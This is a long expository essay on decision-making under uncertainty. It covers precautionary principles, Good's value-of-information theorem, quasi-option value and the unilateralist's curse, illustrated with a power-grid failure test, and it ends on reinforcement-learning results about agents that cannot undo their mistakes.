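- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the actions that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes;
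- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner gives up a little money and rules out a loss that would be unbearable.

Requiring outcomes to be realistic excludes invented disasters, and Hopster reports that everyone working on the principle seems to agree on some such requirement. But the requirement makes the rule hard to apply to the residual state, because nobody can judge whether an outcome is realistic without a description of it. Gardiner's rule is therefore more useful when the probabilities are missing than when the list of outcomes is incomplete.

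Other critics think the rule is unnecessary. Greg Bognar argued that people could treat unknown probabilities as equal, maximise expected value, and reach the same answers in the cases that Gardiner's rule covers. The usual reply is that assigning equal probabilities gives a false appearance of knowledge. If the operator lists two states, "the test starts a cascade" and "it does not", Bognar's method puts q at 50%, which no engineer believes. Thalos argues in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that a handful of different practices from navigation fit our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single rule.

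People who agree that they should be cautious may still disagree about which action is cautious. Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The harm to the animals counts as 5 and the death of the lake as 12. Experts disagree about whether the lake will be saved by the iron, will recover without it, or will die either way.

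| Action | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice, while minimax regret favours adding the iron. Minimax regret seems the more sensible rule here, because maximin's choice depends only on the state in which the lake is already lost, just as it depended earlier on the storm that wrecks the grid whatever the operator does.

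### Matching the precaution to the evidence

Daniel Steel's 2014 account of the precautionary principle starts from the requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. People then choose a harm to avoid, a level of evidence that triggers action, and a precaution, rather than follow a fixed decision rule. Steel requires these to be proportionate, meaning that the precaution is consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

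If a merely conceivable harm were enough to trigger the precautionary principle, it would rule out nearly every precaution, since nearly every precaution could conceivably do harm. Steel sets the safety target first and then uses the lowest standard of evidence that avoids this contradiction.

Alan Randall argues that a good remedy both protects people from a threat and produces evidence about it. The more likely a remedy is to produce evidence, the less evidence people should demand before trying it. A well-contained failure test could count as such a remedy, so precaution may sometimes require one.

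### Avoiding catastrophe before anything else

Steel later worked with Paul Bartha on a mathematical version that Bartha and Tyler DesRoches had developed. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out how it works. Each outcome gets two values. The first, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, u₂, covers ordinary costs and benefits. For any action A, the expected value of u₁ is

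EU₁(A) = −P(catastrophe | A)

The rule is to choose the action with the higher EU₁, which is the one with the lower probability of catastrophe, and to use the expected value of u₂ only to break ties. The model is called "lexical" because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Steel and Bartha extend the model to cases with several possible catastrophes in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023).

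This rule always gives a recommendation, but under it no ordinary benefit can justify an action that is even a billionth more likely to end in catastrophe than the alternative. Bartha and DesRoches defend this on practical grounds, arguing that when the stakes are high and hard to quantify, simply giving priority to avoiding catastrophe may produce better decisions than a calculation that needs exact probabilities.

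Stefánsson grants that this may be true in practice but objects to the line between catastrophic and ordinary outcomes. Suppose a government decides that x patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe. Its experts agree that avoiding a lockdown would put at most x − 1 patients there, and the government judges that the economic gain justifies this. Then an unreliable expert says the number will be x. If there is any chance this expert is right, no economic gain is large enough to justify avoiding the lockdown, even though one extra patient makes very little difference to society.

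Making the line between catastrophic and non-catastrophic outcomes vague does not help much. If cases that differ by one patient always count as on the same side, a series of small steps can each look worth taking and still end somewhere clearly catastrophic. The rule ranks that end point below the starting point, so its rankings form a cycle. The rule could instead treat every option as impermissible, but that would leave the government unable to act. The objection is weaker for harms such as extinction, because coming close to extinction may be different in kind from extinction itself.

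### Ruin and repeated tests

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strict principle but reserve it for the few cases that risk ruin, a loss from which a whole system cannot recover, such as human extinction. They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking ruin without near-certainty that it is safe, and that whoever proposes the action bears the burden of proof. For local harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

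Their main argument is about repetition. If every test has the same independent probability p of causing ruin, the probability that at least one of n tests causes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Taleb and colleagues use a risk of one in ten thousand as an example.

| Number of tests | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

With repeated exposure, the probability of ruin approaches 1 however small the risk is each time, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

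That conclusion doesn't follow for a single test, whose risk is still only 0.01%. They answer that anyone who accepts this risk once has just as much reason to accept it again. This is a fair warning to an institution that approves tests one at a time, but the institution could limit the total risk in advance. At 0.01% per test, 100 tests carry a total risk of just under 1%. If testers learn enough from each test to halve the risk of the next, the total stays below 0.02% however many tests they run.

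The formula also assumes that each test brings an independent risk. Suppose the testers think there is a 1% chance that their kind of test is dangerous, in which case each test has a 1% chance of causing ruin. Otherwise the tests are completely safe. The risk of a single test is again one in ten thousand, but the risk of an endless series never rises above 1%, because whether this kind of test is dangerous doesn't change from one test to the next.

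Risks also accumulate when people do nothing. Suppose a hidden defect has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing ruin each year. A single test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, but otherwise lets people find and remove the defect. Leaving the defect in place for ten years is about as dangerous as running the test. Leaving it for a century is about ten times as dangerous, so over that period the argument from accumulation supports running the test once.

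Taleb and colleagues would be suspicious of deliberately triggering failures, because they warn that interventions meant to prevent harm often create new dangers. They prefer to remove the source of the threat, but people can't remove a defect they haven't found.

They also argue that ruin is infinitely harmful, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. This gives a clear answer if only one option carries a risk of ruin. If both do, both have infinite expected harm, so expected harm can't be used to rank them. People then have to compare the probabilities of ruin directly, as under the lexical rule.

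None of this counts against contained tests. Taleb and colleagues write that "local failure serves as information for improvement", and they recommend barriers that stop shocks from spreading. Their principle depends on knowing beforehand which failures will stay local. They believe analysts can learn this from how a system is connected, without predicting the particular harm. That may be right about a wing on a test rig, but E.ON Netz's staff in 2006 knew that their grid was connected to the rest of Europe's and still expected the effects of switching off a line to stay small.

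"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" treats small amounts of nuclear power as a local risk and genetically modified crops as a systemic one, because modified plants can breed with wild ones and spread. This classification is disputable. The paper dismisses the argument that such crops could prevent famine, on the grounds that hunger comes mainly from bad policy and has other remedies, but it examines the risks of growing the crops far more closely than the risks of going without them.

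### Does the principle forbid everything?

The best-known objection to precautionary principles is that they consider only some of the risks. In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered a strong principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But regulation creates possible risks too. Banning a drug, for example, may harm patients who need it, so the strong principle, taken literally, forbids both the drug and the ban.

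Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds this version, since most formulations require serious harm and some evidence for it. Case studies of past regulation also suggest that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal, so a principle with a reasonable threshold usually applies to only one of them. This reply is a good defense of the Rio text and the European Commission's position, but it is less convincing for the Wingspread statement, which has no threshold of seriousness. It also does not help when both dangers are serious and equally uncertain, as they may be for the grid operator.

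Taleb and colleagues reply differently to the complaint that nothing is ever totally safe. They apply the precautionary principle only to harm that spreads to the whole system, so it doesn't restrict most everyday activities. A person crossing the road may make a fatal mistake, but that doesn't cause everyone else to step into traffic.

Sunstein also argued that weak versions are empty because everybody already agrees that absolute proof is not necessary before acting. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to many past cases in which people used the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulation, even though there was some evidence of harm. Steel adds that even a weak principle restricts how people may decide. When nobody has numerical probabilities, the principle rules out any method of cost-benefit analysis that requires them.

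### The incoherence theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson offered a proof that the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. The proof needs a minimal version of the principle that defenders would accept. Stefánsson (2018) restates this version in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. Under it, people should prefer the act that is less likely to lead to a catastrophe, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, and that the difference in likelihood is large enough.

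Peterson combined this with the condition that a suitable improvement in ordinary outcomes can exactly balance some increase in the likelihood of catastrophe. Many defenders of the principle accept trade-offs. Stefánsson observes that most people who know of the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence still support research on it because it could reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnoses.

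Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson's version is not a fair statement of the principle, because it covers only the most likely catastrophe for each act and assumes that people know all the possible outcomes. The trade-off condition also measures catastrophes and ordinary goods on a common scale, which he thinks goes against the motivation for precaution. Steel made the related objection that someone who can only sort evidence into classes such as "strong" and "minimal" cannot find the improvement that would exactly balance a given increase in risk.

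Stefánsson answers this last objection by weakening the condition so that the improvement must at least make up for the added risk, rather than balance it exactly. With one further technical assumption, a contradiction still follows.

Suppose an operator ignores differences in the probability of catastrophe smaller than 0.001. A small test would add 0.0007 and a large test would add 0.0014, and each step up brings useful information. The operator should prefer the small test to no test, because the added risk is too small to count, and the large test to the small one for the same reason. But the large test adds more than 0.001 compared with no test, so the operator should also prefer no test to the large one, which makes the preferences circular.

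The operator could instead ignore any risk of catastrophe below a fixed level. This avoids the circle but, as with ignoring tiny probabilities, tests that are acceptable one at a time may not be acceptable as a package. To apply the rule consistently, Stefánsson argues, a planner would have to evaluate every policy they will ever consider at the same time, which nobody can do. (Other decision rules can also give different answers for single choices and whole series.)

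These results do not show that every form of precaution is irrational. A defender can refuse all trade-offs with catastrophe, as the lexical rule does, although Boyer-Kassem's opponents find that too extreme. A defender can also give up one of the standard conditions and accept the odd choices that follow. Stefánsson applies the results only where people can compare the likelihoods of outcomes, which leaves out the hardest cases, and notes that nobody had yet formulated a plausible and precise rule, cautious or otherwise, for people who know that their list of outcomes is incomplete.

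### Expected value with honest tails

People may be able to get the caution they want without a special principle. Tomasik (2005), in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, criticises the popular idea that people should assume the worst until somebody proves otherwise. Suppose early studies suggest that one pesticide very probably causes cancer but find no sign that another does. Assuming the worst about both would mean controlling them equally strictly. Tomasik would rather assign them rough probabilities of causing cancer, such as 0.9 and 0.4, even though the numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

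Tomasik still recommends great caution about unprecedented technologies, on expected-value grounds. If molecular nanotechnology works, people can use it for billions of years, so a delay loses little of the benefit, whereas the harm may be permanent if it goes wrong. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng likewise sees no conflict between precaution and maximising expected welfare.

In the grid example, estimating the worst outcomes more realistically makes the operator more cautious without changing the decision rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cascade would be a hundred times worse than the operator assumed. Its average cost then rises from 10,000 to 109,000. If only the test could start a cascade, the largest tolerable q falls roughly tenfold, from 0.0015 to about 0.00014.

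The method works less well where possible losses have no clear upper limit, because the expected loss may not exist. It also works less well where tiny probabilities of enormous losses dominate the sum, as Beckstead and Thomas showed. Finally, it needs values that people can compare. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* gives the example of choosing between saving the life of an 80-year-old and that of a 10-year-old, where people may have no definite preference to put into the calculation.

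Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. One is that people who don't know the probabilities should assume unfavourable ones. The other is that bad outcomes should count for more even when the probabilities are known. Buchak thinks the second is the better basis for precaution. If so, a precise estimate of q would not remove the case for caution, and an operator could reasonably refuse a test that has the higher expected value.

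The expected value formula does not require anyone to look for unlikely but severe outcomes. An operator who wants to run a test can leave the hundredfold cascade out of the calculation and still follow the formula correctly. The official principles address this by setting rules for who must produce evidence and when a lack of proof is no excuse. Those rules seem worth keeping even for someone who would make the final decision by expected value.

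### Cutting the line under each rule

All of these rules would give clearer answers if the test were the only thing that could start a cascade. But the hidden weakness in the grid might also start one, with probability s, if nobody finds and repairs it.

| Rule | Only the test could start a cascade | Leaving the weakness could start one too |
|---|---|---|
| Gardiner's restricted maximin | Do not test | No recommendation, as neither choice guarantees an acceptable outcome |
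| Steel's proportionality | Do not test if the evidence of danger is strong enough | Raise the standard of evidence until only one danger meets it |
| Lexical utility | Do not test | Test if q is no greater than s |
| Expected value | Test if q is below 0.0015 | Test if q is below 0.0015 + s |

Taleb and colleagues would probably leave this decision to expected value, because a grid can recover from a blackout. The official texts do not settle whether to run the test. If we extend the Rio wording from the environment to blackouts, the operator cannot use a lack of proof to justify running the test without cost-effective safeguards or leaving the relay uninspected. The European Commission would have the operator compare the consequences of both choices. Under the Wingspread statement, the operator has to show that the test is safe, but someone could fairly ask for the same proof that leaving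 the grid untested is safe.

Here the lexical rule and expected value disagree only when q exceeds s by less than 0.0015, or by less than 0.00014 if the average cascade costs 109,000. The worse the possible catastrophe, the narrower this range becomes, and outside it both rules favor whichever option is less likely to cause the catastrophe. An operator who accepts either rule therefore needs to know whether q is larger than s, which neither rule determines.

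The operator may be able to avoid the comparison. The Wingspread statement requires people to examine the full range of alternatives, and one alternative is to replace every suspect relay without testing. Suppose this costs 12 and removes the danger. Under the lexical rule, the operator must then choose replacement over a test with any risk, whatever the price. By expected value, the test is better only if q is below 0.0007. But replacement fixes only the relays the operator already suspects, whereas a test on the live grid might reveal a weakness that nobody had thought to look for.

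## What a test is worth: learning, waiting and irreversible harm

Whether to test a suspect relay or replace it without testing depends on what the test result would be worth. The value of information is how much better one expects to do by learning something before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative if learning is free and harmless.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct relative to its own evidence. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had already proved much the same thing in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

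### Why free information cannot lower expected value

In the grid example so far, the repair was free once the test had found the weakness. Suppose now that the repair costs 30 and that the operator can order it with or without a test. For now, assume the test is free and harmless.

| Action | Weakness (0.2) | No weakness (0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grid alone | −100 | 0 | −20 |
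| Repair | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Test, then take the better action | −30 | 0 | −6 |

Without the test, the operator has to pick one action for both columns, and the better one is worth −20. With the test, the operator can pick the better action in each column, which is worth −6 on average. The information is therefore worth 14.

Good's proof generalises this. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the possible results, and let V(A | Eₖ) be the expected value of action A once the person knows the result is Eₖ.

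1. A person who doesn't look must take the same action whatever the result would have been. The best they can expect is the highest value, over all actions A, of P(E₁)V(A | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ)V(A | Eₙ).
2. A person who looks can take the best action for each result. They can expect P(E₁) × [highest V(A | E₁)] + … + P(Eₙ) × [highest V(A | Eₙ)].
3. For any single result, the best action is at least as good as an action fixed in advance. This is still true after multiplying by the probabilities and adding up, so the person who looks can expect at least as much.

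Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, sum it up by saying that the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare it to tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

The gain is zero only if the same action is best whatever the result. Because the gain is an expected one, an unlucky or misleading result can still leave the person worse off.

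### When the test pays for itself

In the grid example, the test costs 5 and yields a net gain of 9 when the repair costs 30. If the repair costs only 4, the operator would repair the line without testing. Testing first would avoid the repair in the 80% of cases where nothing is wrong, saving 3.2 on average. The test is then not worth running, because it costs more than it saves.

| Cost of repair | Best expected value without a test | Value of the information | Net gain after paying 5 |
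|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 (repair) | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| 10 | −10 (repair) | 8 | 3 |
| 20 | −20 (either) | 16 | 11 |
| 30 | −20 (leave alone) | 14 | 9 |
| 80 | −20 (leave alone) | 4 | −1 |

The test saves more than it costs when the repair costs between 6.25 and 75. Above 75, finding the weakness saves too little, because fixing it costs nearly as much as the damage.

An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose a bench test, which can't cause a blackout, also costs 5 but misses the weakness half the time. At a repair cost of 30, its information is worth 7, for a net gain of 2. At a repair cost of 4, its information is worth nothing, because the operator would make the repair whatever the result. Even after a clean result, there is a one in nine chance of a weakness, with an expected loss of 11, which is more than the repair costs.

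### What the proof assumes

Good's result requires that the observation be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that looking must also not affect any event on which the success of an action depends. A failure test deliberately breaks this second condition, because cutting a line to learn about the grid also shocks the grid. Good's proof covers only the value of the learning, so the operator has to subtract the expected harm of the shock from that value.

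If a repair costs 30 and a cascade still costs 10,000, the net gain from the live test is 9 − 10,000q, where q is the chance that the test starts a cascade. The live test is better than leaving the grid alone only if q is below 0.0009. Once q exceeds 0.0007, the bench test is the better choice, even though it misses half the weaknesses.

If the weakness might also start a cascade by itself, with probability s, the operator can accept more risk from the test, up to a limit. The test must be better than leaving the grid alone, which requires q to be below 0.0009 + s, and better than repairing without a test, which requires q to be below 0.0019. However dangerous the suspected weakness is, it can't justify a test with a higher q than 0.0019, because the operator could repair it for 30 instead, so only the chance of finding a problem that nobody suspects could justify a riskier test.

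Good's result also fails if someone can misuse the information. If a test that finds the weakness has a 1 in 100 chance of tipping off a saboteur before the repair, and the attack would cost 10,000, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 20. That is more than the 14 the information was worth, so the operator might do better to repair the line without testing it.

Knowledge can change what an outcome is worth, too. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A free plot summary would spoil the novel, so the reader is better off without the summary. An operator might be in a similar position if the law required it to close any line with a known defect, however small.

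People must also be certain that they will respond rationally to what they learn. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone who is unsure how they will revise their beliefs can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. This seems a real worry for failure tests, because managers may take one clean result as proof that a system is safe.

A stranger failure arises when people can't tell exactly what they have observed. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand and 60 positions, which a person can read only to within one position either way. The person can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The person would lose in the same way at every position,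 and can work this out before looking. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of what a glance tells someone, but if it is right, an imprecise measurement could be worse than none.

The proof also assumes that the list of possible results is complete, which it isn't for a test meant to turn up surprises. The operator could ignore an unforeseen result and act as planned, which suggests that learning of it wouldn't hurt. But they can't work out in advance what a surprise would be worth, so the value of 14 leaves out both what they might learn from an unexpected result and the damage it might do.

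(Good's proof holds a person's values fixed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for people who refine their values as well as their beliefs. That is relevant when the dispute is over how bad a night without power would be.)

### Paying not to know

Good's proof also needs definite probabilities. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are split between the urns. Somebody tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

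Before the draw, the chance of black is one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1 and is worth taking. Now suppose the person can find out for free which urn the coin picked. That urn might contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the chance of black could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet anywhere from −1 to 3.

If this person follows the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule and judges each action by its lowest expected value, they would refuse the bet after learning the urn, whichever it was. Because they can foresee this, they value learning the urn at 0 and not learning it at 1, so they would pay anything up to 1 to stay ignorant. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld described cases of this kind in 2008. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that people who represent their uncertainty with a set of probabilities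 are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information.

Bradley and Steele think paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, so they look for a rule that doesn't require it. The rule they choose rejects an action only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. After learning which urn it is, the person may then either bet or refuse. They are also allowed to pay to avoid learning this, but they never have to.

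They also describe the problem as one facing a committee, which is closer to how people decide on tests. One member is sure that the black marbles are all in the first urn, and another is sure that they are all in the second. If either were choosing the bet alone, they would want to know which urn the coin picked. But each knows that finding out will split the committee, which may then turn down a bet that both had favoured. A safety board might likewise agree on a plan before a test and be deadlocked after it. The remedy is to decide beforehand what the board will do about each result, rather than to cancel the test.

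### Waiting before an act that nobody can undo

A decision-maker can learn before choosing by testing or by waiting. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has extra value when an act is irreversible and new information is on its way. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

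Suppose a landowner can drain a marsh this year or next, and nobody could ever restore it. Draining it this year brings in an extra 10. After that, the drained land is worth 60, unless the marsh was protecting the town downstream from floods, in which case draining it costs 100. The chance that it protects the town is 0.3.

| Choice | Extra gain this year | Later, if the marsh doesn't protect the town (0.7) | Later, if it does (0.3) | Expected value |
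|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain it now | 10 | 60 | −100 | 22 |
| Wait, learn nothing, drain it next year | 0 | 60 | −100 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the answer, drain it only if safe | 0 | 60 | 0 | 42 |

If nobody will have learned anything new by next year, the landowner should drain the marsh now. If hydrologists will have settled the question by then, waiting gives up 10 but avoids an expected loss of 30, so it is better by 20. The quasi-option value, which is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, is also 30.

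Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, derive the general rule that in an all-or-nothing choice of this kind, it is better to wait if the first period's gain is less than the expected loss that waiting avoids. If draining early brought in 40 instead of 10, the landowner should drain at once, even though the draining couldn't be undone.

Fisher and Hanemann are correcting analysts who replace an uncertain future with its average. In the example, the average for next year is 12, and an analyst who uses only that number will overlook the chance to change course. But Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value is a product of a correct analysis, not a separate benefit. An analyst who has already counted the 42 would count the same value twice by adding a bonus of 30 for caution.

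Irreversibility can be a reason to act early as well as a reason to wait. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that it can lower or raise early investment, depending on which direction of change may become impossible. The same applies to tests, because the chance to run one safely can disappear. An operator can safely trip a new power line while nobody depends on it, but not after it becomes a hospital's only supply.

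### When waiting teaches nothing

The argument for waiting assumes the information will arrive anyway. Freeman pointed out that the conclusion changes if people can learn only by acting, as did Miller and Lad (1984) independently in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. Suppose no study can show whether the marsh protects the town, but draining a tenth of it would. The landowner could drain that tenth, get a tenth of the gains and losses, and decide about the rest next year.

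| Choice | Expected value if a study will settle the question | Expected value if only draining will |
|---|---|---|
| Drain all of it now | 22 | 22 |
| Wait a year | 42 | 12 |
| Drain a tenth now, then decide | 40 | 40 |

The trial earns 1 this year, and next year it leads to a gain of 60 if the marsh is unimportant or a loss of 10 if it is important, which comes to 40 on average. Doing nothing is now the worst choice in the table. A landowner who doesn't know which column applies also has good reason to run the trial, since it does only 2 worse than waiting if a study would have settled the matter and 28 better if not.

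Later work on active learning extends this to people who choose repeatedly and pick some actions partly for what they will reveal. Suppose a familiar method pays 5 every time, while an untried one pays 10 every time with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The untried method has an expected value of 3, so someone who always takes the best-looking option will never try it and never find out. One trial costs 2 on average. But there is a 0.3 chance that it will add 5 to every later round, which is worth 1.5 per round, so the trial pays off if there are at least two more rounds to come. (This assumes that a bad trial costs only one round. A learner who could be ruined by it may have no safe way to explore.)

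This is the formal case for testing beyond what one's model can predict. If an error in the model shows up only when something disturbs the system, more years of quiet operation will not reveal it. The operator would discover it in the next severe fault, too late to choose the time or limit the damage.

Fisher and Hanemann doubt that this situation is common. Finding out whether there is oil off the coast of California does require exploratory drilling. But when the uncertainty is about environmental damage or the value of a wilderness, they think separate research, such as laboratory work on the medicinal properties of plants, can usually resolve it.

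In 2006, the power grid dispatchers at E.ON Netz could have asked RWE for the relay setting they lacked, so a test would have been a dangerous way to get it. In 1996, by contrast, only a disturbance showed that the grid planners' model was wrong.

Where acting is the only way to learn, the case for a small test still depends on several conditions, starting with whether its effects are small or reversible. A small action can have large effects. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia and released them without containment, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

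The result must also hold at full scale, a familiar problem for engineers who test small models or single parts. Draining a tenth of the marsh might cause no flooding even if draining all of it would. If the trial fails to reveal the danger with probability m, it is worth 40 − 27m, which is better than draining everything at once as long as m is below two-thirds.

That margin is generous only because this landowner would otherwise have drained the marsh anyway. If a flood would cause a loss of 200, draining everything now has an expected value of −8, and the landowner should leave the marsh alone. A landowner who took a trial that misses the danger 80% of the time at face value would then usually see no flooding and drain the rest. Relying on the trial in this way has an expected value of about −6, compared with 0 for never starting.

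Finally, the value of a test depends on whether somebody acts on the result. In the grid example, suppose the test finds the weakness, but the probability that the company pays for the repair is only a. The information is then worth 14a instead of 14, and the test covers its cost of 5 only if a is above about 0.36. An operator with no repair budget should get one before running the test.

### Who decides

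All these calculations assume a single decision-maker, but often several groups could each run the same test without the others' consent. Bostrom and his colleagues point out that the test then goes ahead if even one group favours it, and that group is likely to be the one that has most overestimated the test's value. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased.

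In their model, N groups each estimate the value of an action to everyone. Each estimate is the true value V plus an independent random error, and a group acts if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the probability that at least one group acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose four grid operators share a network, and any of them can cut a particular line to see what happens. The true value of the test is −1, so nobody should run it. But the errors in the operators' estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so an operator could easily overestimate it by enough to favour the test.

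| Number of operators able to run the test | Chance that somebody runs it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

Each operator is right 84% of the time, yet with four of them it is a coin toss whether the harmful test takes place.

One remedy is for each group to require a higher estimate before acting. Rational bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because winning suggests that they have overestimated it. If true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four. The groups could also vote, or let one group decide. The same model shows how each rule would treat a harmful test and an equally beneficial one.

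| Rule for four operators | Chance of running a test worth −1 | Chance of running a test worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may run it if their estimate is above 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Anyone may run it if their estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| One operator, named in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| At least three of the four must agree | 1% | 88% |
| Any operator may veto it | 0.1% | 50% |

Operators can use the higher threshold without talking to each other or knowing who the others are, but they need a rough idea of how many there are. A vote stops nearly all the harmful tests and allows most of the beneficial ones. A veto reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic operator decides, and half of the beneficial tests never happen. A precautionary rule that lets any objector block a test has the same defect.

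Scientists have sometimes managed to make such decisions together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the pause until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

It is less clear who should have a vote. Limiting the vote to groups able to run the test excludes those who chose never to develop the ability because they thought it a bad idea. It also excludes the people who would bear the consequences, such as the customers in a grid test.

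The main objection to all this is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a bias towards it was useful. Neither reply shows whether a given field today has too many risky tests or too few.

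The model also assumes that the operators' errors are independent, which is doubtful for failure tests. If all four operators take their estimates from the same simulation, they will tend to be wrong together. The curse is then weaker, since four operators are hardly more likely than one to make the mistake, but a vote also helps less, since operators who agree may share the same error. Before relying on three votes out of four, the operators should find out whether any of them used a different simulation.

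## What can be proved about learners that cannot undo their mistakes

The untried method in the last section was worth a trial because a bad result would waste only one round. Suppose instead that the learner must make a permanent choice between two actions. One gives high reward forever and the other low reward, and the learner cannot tell in advance which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). The learner can find out only by taking one of the actions, after which it cannot switch.

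No learning method can guarantee a solution to this problem without an extra assumption. Several recent theorems show which assumptions are enough.

### The assumption that every mistake can be undone

The theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting. In each round the agent picks an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well things are going. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

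Researchers usually judge an agent by its regret, which here means the total reward it misses compared with some better policy. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round and Hell gives 0, an agent that guesses has an expected regret of about half the number of rounds. A good learning method has "sublinear" regret, meaning its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whereas the guesser's expected average stays at about one half.

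Most methods with proven sublinear regret essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. This works if the agent can make up for any error later. Researchers often meet this condition by resetting the agent from time to time or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other.

A standard of optimality can also compare an agent only with the best it could do from its current position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two such standards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in some large class, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, so it may keep making serious errors, but in an ever smaller share of rounds. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent that enters an inescapable hell counts as optimal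 under both standards, because no other policy would do better there.

A standard that forgives Hell might seem easy to meet safely, but it is not.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that must be asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their "No Heaven" assumption is that in the true environment no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. (An agent that had found such a course could reasonably stop looking for a better one.)

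For the strong standard, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the agent keeps coming across a red lever. It pulls the lever ten times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the eleventh pull, after which every reward is 1.
3. Because the agent never makes the eleventh pull, it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
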